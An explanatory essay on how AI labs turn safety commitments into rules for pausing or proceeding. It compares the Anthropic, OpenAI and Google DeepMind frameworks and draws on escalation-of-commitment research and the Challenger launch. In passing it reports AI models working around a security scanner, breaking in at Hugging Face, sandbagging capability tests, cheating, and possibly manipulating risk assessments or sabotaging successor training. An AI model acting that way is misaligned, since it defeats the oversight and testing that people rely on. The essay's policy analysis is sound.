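# Turning "safety first" into a rule for pausing or proceeding at an AI lab

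## What a pause-or-proceed rule is made of

A pause-or-proceed rule states when an AI company must stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a model, and when it may proceed. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, commonly promise to put safety first. That promise alone is not enough to decide whether a training run should start on a given date, so a company has to set in advance what would make it stop, how much evidence that takes and who gives the order.

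Most pause-or-proceed rules are part of safety frameworks, the policies that companies publish for severe risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the policies and for halting development in eight. Six had both, and one, from the Canadian company Cohere, had neither.

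Three frameworks matter most here because they govern the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is voluntary and matches dangerous abilities with the safeguards they call for. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version ties most firm promises of delay to what competitors are doing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into High, which require safeguards before release, and Critical, which also require them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, centres on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

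### From training to release

Training usually begins with a very large body of text and other data, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Along the way, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). They can test a checkpoint, deploy it or train it further.

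The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model, often to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. External deployment, or release, opens the model to customers and the public. OpenAI divides its safeguards by the same stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. During research it contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely, and after release it adds protection against misuse at scale.

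The stages overlap, since staff can use one checkpoint while training continues on the next. A stop order therefore has to specify what it blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) gives the choices as external deployment, internal deployment and the training of later checkpoints.

OpenAI has stopped at two of these points. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Separately, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a new model after incidents that included the model deliberately working around a security scanner. At release, a company can withhold a model or limit it to users it trusts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI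 training* (September 2026) also proposes a regular checkpoint for the decision, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

A rule that covers only release applies too late for some risks. Outside evaluators have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that a misaligned model in internal use might tamper with the training of its successor, and no decision about release would prevent that.

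A lab can stop its models quickly, but whoever gives the order knows that restarting them will be slow and costly. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can halt the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

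### Why faster research makes the decision harder

AI systems do a growing share of the work in building AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI treat heavy automation of that work as a danger in its own right. Anthropic reasons that automated research could speed up progress so much that every other threat on its list develops very quickly. One of its markers for this danger is a doubling of the pace of progress. If effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double pace. One of OpenAI's Critical markers is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. At that pace, an advance like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks, so if a safeguard took eight weeks to build, two such advances would happen in the meantime.

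Testing is harder to shorten. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead put more weight on automated tests, since the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Automation makes it possible to run more tests, but it helps less with problems that take time to appear, and annawang expects more of those as models work in swarms, keep memories and carry out long tasks.

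The evidence also becomes harder to trust once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Anthropic warns that analysts must then consider whether a model has manipulated the results. A company that suspends a model may also lose that model's help with safety work. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models.

### The six parts of a rule

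Any pause-or-proceed rule has to specify a trigger, a standard of evidence, a decision-maker, a default, a consequence and an amendment procedure. If the written rule omits one of these, the people in charge at the time decide it.

The trigger is what makes the rule apply. In the three frameworks it is usually an ability of the model. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A date, an amount of compute or an incident could also be the trigger.

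The standard of evidence sets what the company must be sure of and how sure it must be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not express that certainty as a probability. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Where Anthropic's standard applies, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

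At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision in most cases. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under OpenAI's framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can act without it, although the board may reverse a decision. Google DeepMind identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance function".

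The default determines what happens while the evidence is unclear, so two otherwise identical rules can require opposite actions if their defaults differ. Under Google DeepMind's rule, a model reaches the company's level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. OpenAI promises early work on safeguards for a model that appears likely to cross a threshold, and extra safeguards for one it forecasts to reach Critical. But its instruction to halt development applies to the Critical level itself.

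The consequence is what the company must stop doing and until when. OpenAI must hold back release of a model at its High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Google DeepMind requires approval of its safeguards before external deployment, and for some risks before high-risk internal deployment, but it expressly exempts further development. Anthropic commits to delay if it clearly leads the field or if its competitors already have strong safeguards. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

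The last part is the procedure for amending the rule. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI puts proposed changes through the same process as other decisions under its framework, which ends with the chief executive or a delegate. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends the new version to its "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

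### Six questions about enforcement

Each part yields a question about whether the rule would hold against a company that wanted to go on. A "yes" makes evasion harder.

1. **Trigger:** can someone outside the company see that the trigger has occurred?
2. **Evidence:** would two competent people with the same evidence agree on whether it meets the standard?
3. **Decider:** can someone who gains nothing from going on order a stop?
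4. **Default:** does work stop while the evidence remains unclear?
5. **Consequence:** does the rule block a definite act until a definite condition, so that a breach would show?
6. **Amendment:** does changing or waiving the rule need the consent of someone it does not bind?

Most triggers do badly on visibility because they depend on tests that the company runs on models nobody else has. That may be changing, since Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo cautions that the arrangement may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. On agreement about evidence, Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

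A rule can pass all six tests and still be a poor rule. "No training before 1 June" is visible, definite and easy to check, yet it has no connection to how dangerous the model is. "No training until catastrophic risk is contained" is aimed at the right thing, but two honest experts could argue for months over whether the condition had been met. There is also a case for letting companies revise their rules. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 because, it said, they could miss new risks or require more caution than the danger warranted. The sixth question therefore allows for revision and concerns who must agree to it.

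### An invented case

The kinds of rule are easier to compare when each is applied to the same invented case. In it, a lab plans to start a training run on 1 March. Tests cannot rule out that the lab's current model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, and the safeguard for that threshold is unfinished.

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Planned start of the run | 1 March |
| Test result | Cannot rule out that the current model has crossed the threshold |
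| Time needed to finish the safeguard | 8 weeks |
| Cost of delay | $50 million a week |
| Rival's release | In 10 weeks |
| Chance of severe harm if the lab goes ahead without the safeguard | 1 in 1,000 (range: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) |
| Share of compute for safety work | 12%, against a promised 20% |

Counting from 1 March, the lab would finish the safeguard on 26 April, having lost $400 million. The rival would release on 10 May, two weeks later.

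A simple expected-cost calculation still leaves the lab with a choice to make. Suppose the safeguard would remove the whole risk. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, waiting is worth $400 million if severe harm would cost at least $400 billion. The break-even figure falls to $40 billion at 1 in 100 and rises to $4 trillion at 1 in 10,000. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By that standard, the central estimate is close to break-even on money alone, and the range is wide enough to support either answer. The lab also pays for the delay, while most of the harm would fall on people outside it.

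The unclear test result has a close parallel. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. After gathering more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The invented lab has to decide on 1 March without knowing how its own further tests will turn out.

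## How pressure inside an organisation weakens a stop rule

People can sincerely accept a stop rule and later set it aside without deciding to be reckless. They write the rule while stopping is still a remote possibility. Then they put money and reputation into a project, get used to warnings that aren't followed by harm, and start expecting people with doubts to prove their concerns. By the time the rule applies, these changes have made stopping look like a mistake.

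### Why a good rule looks costly later

Economists call part of this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for flood defences there. But once houses are built there, protecting them is worth the money. Builders can foresee this, so the announcement does not deter them.

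A lab can benefit from promising to obey a stop rule and later want to break it, even if it has learned nothing new about the danger. Suppose a lab thinks, a year ahead, that there is a 1 in 10 chance its rule will force a $400 million delay. Suppose also that the promise to obey the rule earns it $100 million worth of trust from staff, customers and regulators. The expected cost of the delay is $40 million, so the promise is worth making. If the rule does require the delay, the lab faces the full $400 million and has already received much of the benefit of that trust. It will then want to proceed unless it puts the cost of the lost trust and added danger from breaking the rule at more than $400 million.

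### Escalation of commitment

People may also stick to a course because they chose it. When the course is going badly, psychologists call this escalation of commitment. The best-known demonstration is an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, in which he asked 240 undergraduates to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, which showed the chosen division doing either well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

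*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had themselves chosen which division to fund gave it 64.8% of the new money after bad results, but only 46.0% after good ones. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest more in a failing choice to show that it was right.

Later experiments have not upheld the most striking part of this result. Armstrong and colleagues moved the decision to advertising and product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, the students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. They also point out that Staw's students lacked the information to work out future returns. Staw's students could have defended backing either division, so the experiment could not show that they chose badly.

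Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated Staw's design with 365 Polish speakers and found that responsibility for the first choice made no difference (*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, 2021). Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues did find an effect of responsibility in a replication with 400 people (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025). After bad results, people gave $8.4 million to a division they had chosen themselves and $7.0 million to one they had inherited. After good results, they gave $11.5 million and $9.0 million. Both groups therefore gave less after bad results than after good ones, the reverse of Staw's finding. Dhanda and colleagues found no effect of responsibility in another experiment, about a bet on when a bus would arrive.

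The safest reading is that people sometimes favour a project because it is theirs, but that bad news does not reliably make them more committed to it. It is uncertain how far this applies to executives. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) notes that most of these experiments used hypothetical scenarios and that hardly any tested responsibility with real consequences.

There is better evidence that stopping can damage a leader's reputation. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) described a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence for finishing the inferior product than for dropping it. In a second experiment, 602 people could send money to a partner. They sent 60% of their allowance to partners who had persisted and 47% to those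 who had stopped.

Dorison and colleagues suggest that persistence earns trust because it looks consistent. A published stop rule might therefore help the person who has to use it, since stopping would then look consistent too, though the experiments did not test this.

### How O-ring damage became normal

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows several of these pressures at work in one organisation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and cold made the rubber stiff and slow to close the gap.

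Engineers had known about trouble with the rings for more than four years. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one of them, which the design did not allow for. They investigated, concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and accepted the risk. When more flights damaged the rings, the engineers investigated and accepted the risk again, each time reassured by another successful flight.

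The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group notices a departure from what it expected, finds a reason to tolerate it, and then judges the next departure against the level it tolerated. Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence in NASA's records: a sign of danger appeared, and officials acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched again.

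NASA even had a stop rule for the joint. In July 1985, after gas had burned through a primary O-ring, the Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, which meant the shuttle should not fly until engineers had resolved the problem or managers had formally waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

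The forecast for the launch was exceptionally cold for Florida. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. The engineers recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, and they expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

The 53-degree figure was the ring temperature on the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when a large amount of soot had blown past the primary seals. But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold looked doubtful. NASA asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint and that the eve of a launch was a bad time to create one, and asked whether Thiokol wanted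 NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol therefore still had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their warnings. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had supported the 53-degree limit, but he now joined three other managers in recommending launch. The engineers had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed it.

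The managers had reversed the burden of proof. In a normal flight review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers that night had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund gave similar testimony. When there is little data, this reversal alone can decide the outcome, because neither side can prove its case and the side with the burden of proof loses.

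Better analysis would have helped the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger. On the call the night before the launch, participants compared only flights on which O-rings had been damaged. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, later counted every flight. It found that heat had damaged O-rings on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

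### Did the managers knowingly break the rules?

In its 1986 report, the Commission called the launch decision flawed. The top officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

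On Vaughan's account, the managers who approved the Challenger launch followed the rules, and years of accepted damage had made the launch look like an ordinary risk. Many people had concluded from the inquiry that managers under schedule pressure knew the launch was dangerous and broke the rules to go ahead. Vaughan suspected much the same at first but changed her mind after working through the records. The waivers were part of NASA's own procedure, and managers used them openly. On the last night, Marshall demanded the kind of quantitative evidence it always demanded and obtained the contractor's written approval.

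Some testimony doesn't fit Vaughan's account well. Boisjoly saw the demand for proof as a break with normal practice. McDonald had objected that Thiokol had qualified the boosters only down to 40°F. NASA managers replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, a huge mass that hardly cools overnight. McDonald called that reading asinine because it would let the boosters pass even after hours in extreme cold. Vaughan's explanation is strongest for the years of waivers, but pressure from the customer better explains the final half-hour, when Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

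The dispute matters for designing a stop rule because each account calls for a different remedy. Penalties can deter managers who knowingly break a rule, but they have little effect on managers who believe they are complying. Those managers need their judgement checked by someone who has not spent years getting used to the warnings.

### Removing one's own options

One answer to time inconsistency is precommitment, which means removing one's own later options. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes the standard example from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them beforehand to ignore any order to release him. The plan works only if the ropes hold and the crew refuses his later orders.

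A promise that its maker can revise is a much weaker precommitment. The maker can still choose any option, though some would have consequences, mainly embarrassment. Revising the promise can reduce even the embarrassment, since a company that changes its rule before acting has not technically broken it. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause was a promise of this kind, and the company has since made it more conditional.

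An organisation can make a stop rule harder to override by giving the decision to people who did not start the project, as medical trials do with independent monitoring committees. Direct evidence for this in companies is modest. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the idea in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. The replication catalogue in FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 study of whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation of commitment, and records its outcome as mixed.

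An easier method is to plan in advance to stop and think at a particular moment. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger et al., 2017) reports three experiments, two of them based on poker, in which people who made such a plan were less likely to stick to a failing course. But a plan to deliberate doesn't rule out any option, and half an hour of deliberation at Thiokol ended in the wrong decision.

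### The case for flexible rules

Binding rules also have a serious drawback. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule always covers some cases outside its purpose and misses some within it. Thiokol's engineers, for example, chose 53°F as their limit because it was the coldest temperature they had experience of, and they had no evidence that flights became safe at that point. A binding 53°F rule would have stopped Challenger on 28 January, but it would have permitted launches between 53°F and 63°F, a range in which every flight so far had come back with damaged rings.

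A rule written before a lab knows the relevant facts can also be too strict. Suppose the invented lab commits to waiting eight weeks for its safeguard, and on 8 March a better test shows that the current model is well below the threshold. The lab would still have to wait seven more weeks, at a cost of $350 million, for protection it did not need. If it had planned to use the new model for safety research, the delay could add to the danger.

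In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in which a central bank follows a rule but can override it by accepting a penalty, so it does so only in extreme conditions. An AI company might similarly have to publish its reasons or get an outside body's consent before overriding its stop rule. The requirement has to be demanding enough to deter the company, because a critical news story will not restrain a lab that stands to save $400 million by proceeding.

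New evidence about the danger is a good reason to override or revise a stop rule, because the people who wrote the rule did not have it. The expense of stopping is usually a poor reason, since they already knew that stopping would be expensive.

### The pressures on the invented lab

In the invented case, each part of the lab's rule is open to a different pressure.

| Pressure | Part of the rule it attacks | What people would argue |
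|---|---|---|
| Staff have spent months preparing the run | Evidence | The tests are good enough, and the worrying result is probably noise |
| The lab gives 12% of its compute to safety, against a promised 20%, and nothing has gone wrong | Trigger | Small departures from the framework are normal and need no response |
| The start date is fixed | Default | The doubters have to show that the model is dangerous |
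| Each week of delay costs $50 million | Consequence | The run can start now while engineers finish the safeguard |
| The person who orders a stop may lose colleagues' trust | Decider | Someone more senior should make this decision |
| A rival will release its model in 10 weeks | Amendment | The rule assumed that the lab could afford to wait |

The rule's default is the part most exposed to pressure, because the tests cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The run starts on 1 March if the doubters have to prove danger, but waits for the safeguard or a clearer test if the lab has to prove safety. The safeguard should be ready two weeks before the rival's release, so a delay of more than two weeks would leave the lab still waiting when the rival launches, just as calls to amend the rule would be strongest.

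## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

The invented lab's problem comes from the capability threshold, the most common kind of pause-or-proceed rule. Under this if-then rule, a company whose model can do a certain dangerous thing must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. A company with weak models has to do little, and its obligations grow only as its models become more dangerous.

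Companies start from a threat model, an account of how a person with an AI model, or the model acting alone, could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes to that harm and defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need. Letting a model attack a real power grid would be dangerous, so testers use tasks that stand in for real attacks. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a biological weapon, and whether it can use relevant tools such as online ordering.

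OpenAI also decides in advance which score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores alongside any other evidence. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

A low score means little if the testers failed to get the model to perform at its best. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests and gives them the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

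### How the three frameworks define their levels

OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

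A model at the High level needs safeguards before release and strong security for its weights during development. If it is High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 text specifies none, so the halt has no defined end. OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level, and it has since found that Astra met that level for cybersecurity.

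Google DeepMind has Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to significant risks at a lower level of ability. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to work out its circumstances and get around basic oversight. Most of the definitions contain no numbers. For instance, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

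Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. A model that triggers an alert gets closer analysis and a response plan. If the analysts judge that the model is still far from the Critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include resetting the alert. This is sensible when the alert was badly placed, but NASA came to accept damaged O-rings through the same kind of adjustment, so a reset needs new evidence about the danger the alert was meant to detect.

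Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** the model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
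- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to make damaging sabotage plausible.
- **Automated research:** AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Only the recommendations require a strong argument that the risk is under control, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve existing protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore does not have to stop anything when a model crosses an RSP threshold, unless one of its commitments tied to competitors applies.

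### When a test can no longer rule a capability out

A test can rule out a capability only while the model fails it. Suppose a real cyberattack requires every skill in a set of practice tasks, and others too. A model that fails the tasks probably cannot carry out the attack, but once it passes them all, the test cannot show whether it can, even if repeated. Researchers call such a test saturated. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

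A model's failure on a capability test has also become less reassuring, because the model may recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and its test would miss a real crossing one time in three but never raise a false alarm. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has crossed the threshold falls to 1 in 13. If sandbagging raises the miss rate to two in three, the chance falls only to 1 in 7.

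Testers have some ways to check for this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. But METR relied partly on what the company told it, and expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

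OpenAI has a simpler fallback: testers who cannot overcome sandbagging can assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. This protects against hidden abilities but will also produce false alarms. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep sabotage risk contained, partly because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

When test results are unclear, what happens next depends on what has to be proven. Anthropic's 2024 rule required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If a company instead waits for proof that the model has crossed the threshold, the same unclear result lets it continue.

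A cautious default will sometimes stop harmless work, possibly for a long time, because tests built from easier tasks saturate before models become dangerous. A permissive default avoids these delays but may never stop any work, because the clearest proof of a dangerous ability is someone using it. The cautious default makes more sense when the possible harm is irreversible and a better test is only weeks away. It is harder to defend if nobody knows how to build a better test.

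### Measuring automated research

A threshold can be hard to measure even when its definition includes numbers, as with automated research. All three companies watch for AI that could replace researchers and for AI that speeds up progress, but their thresholds differ.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Double the earlier rate |
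| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could replace any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly equal cost | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |

A doubling would meet Anthropic's test for speed but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording leaves open whether a doubling is substantial.

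Meeting either of Anthropic's two tests is enough to cross its threshold. The replacement test is hard to run because no company will stop all its researchers from working to find out whether AI can replace them. The acceleration test has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress that is twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest earlier progress over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. A doubling that came only from more staff or computing power would not meet the second condition.

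Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since rewriting the RSP in February 2026. Version 3.1, in April, changed how the company would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave only a general reason, that further discussion had led it to bring the text closer to its underlying intent.

In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but this would not count. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes AI better at an increasing speed, and steady progress might not speed up. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult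 to operationalize".

The July wording fits that aim, but it leaves out the risks of sabotage and unreliable evidence. The lab in the example would have to worry about both because half its progress would come from AI, even though that progress was not speeding up. This makes Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage more important.

People can also easily confuse faster researchers with faster progress. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, 81-fold growth takes two years. To reach it in one year while computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

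Researchers would need to speed up even more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the current figure at roughly ten times, because ideas become harder to find as research speeds up, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If this model is roughly right, staff could be ten times as productive while capabilities improve only twice as fast.

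### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside organization METR, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an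 acceleration of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also studied Anthropic's progress up to October. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

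Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, read these findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra also reports that Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The RSP's wording helps Cotra's case, since it requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling and that automation is plausibly behind much of it.

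On the published evidence, Anthropic has more likely than not met the wording of its acceleration test, but a fair-minded reader could disagree. The range extends well below two as well as above it. METR's staff based their judgement on well-specified tasks, according to Brinsa, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and models may improve more slowly at work that is hard to score.

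METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public got METR's conclusions, which is more than the RSP alone would have given it, but it cannot check how METR reached them.

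Anthropic itself determines whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and crossing one does not by itself require a pause. If it found that it had, its models would count as "highly capable", and it would have to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Its promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, or when competitors have strong safeguards, could also take effect.

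### Testing schedules and safety margins

A company does not test its models continuously, so a threshold needs a safety margin to cover capability gains between tests. With the margin, the company should get a warning while a model is still well short of dangerous capability, and so have time to prepare. The first RSP used a sixfold margin in effective compute.

Acceleration uses up that time quickly. The figures below follow from Anthropic's illustrative growth rates.

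| Time since the last test | Growth at the normal pace (9-fold a year) | Growth at double the pace (81-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 7 months | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |

Growth compounds, so the growth factor for six months is the square root of the factor for a year. A sixfold margin lasts nearly ten months at the normal pace but just under five months at double that pace, so growth would exceed the margin before a six-monthly test could catch it.

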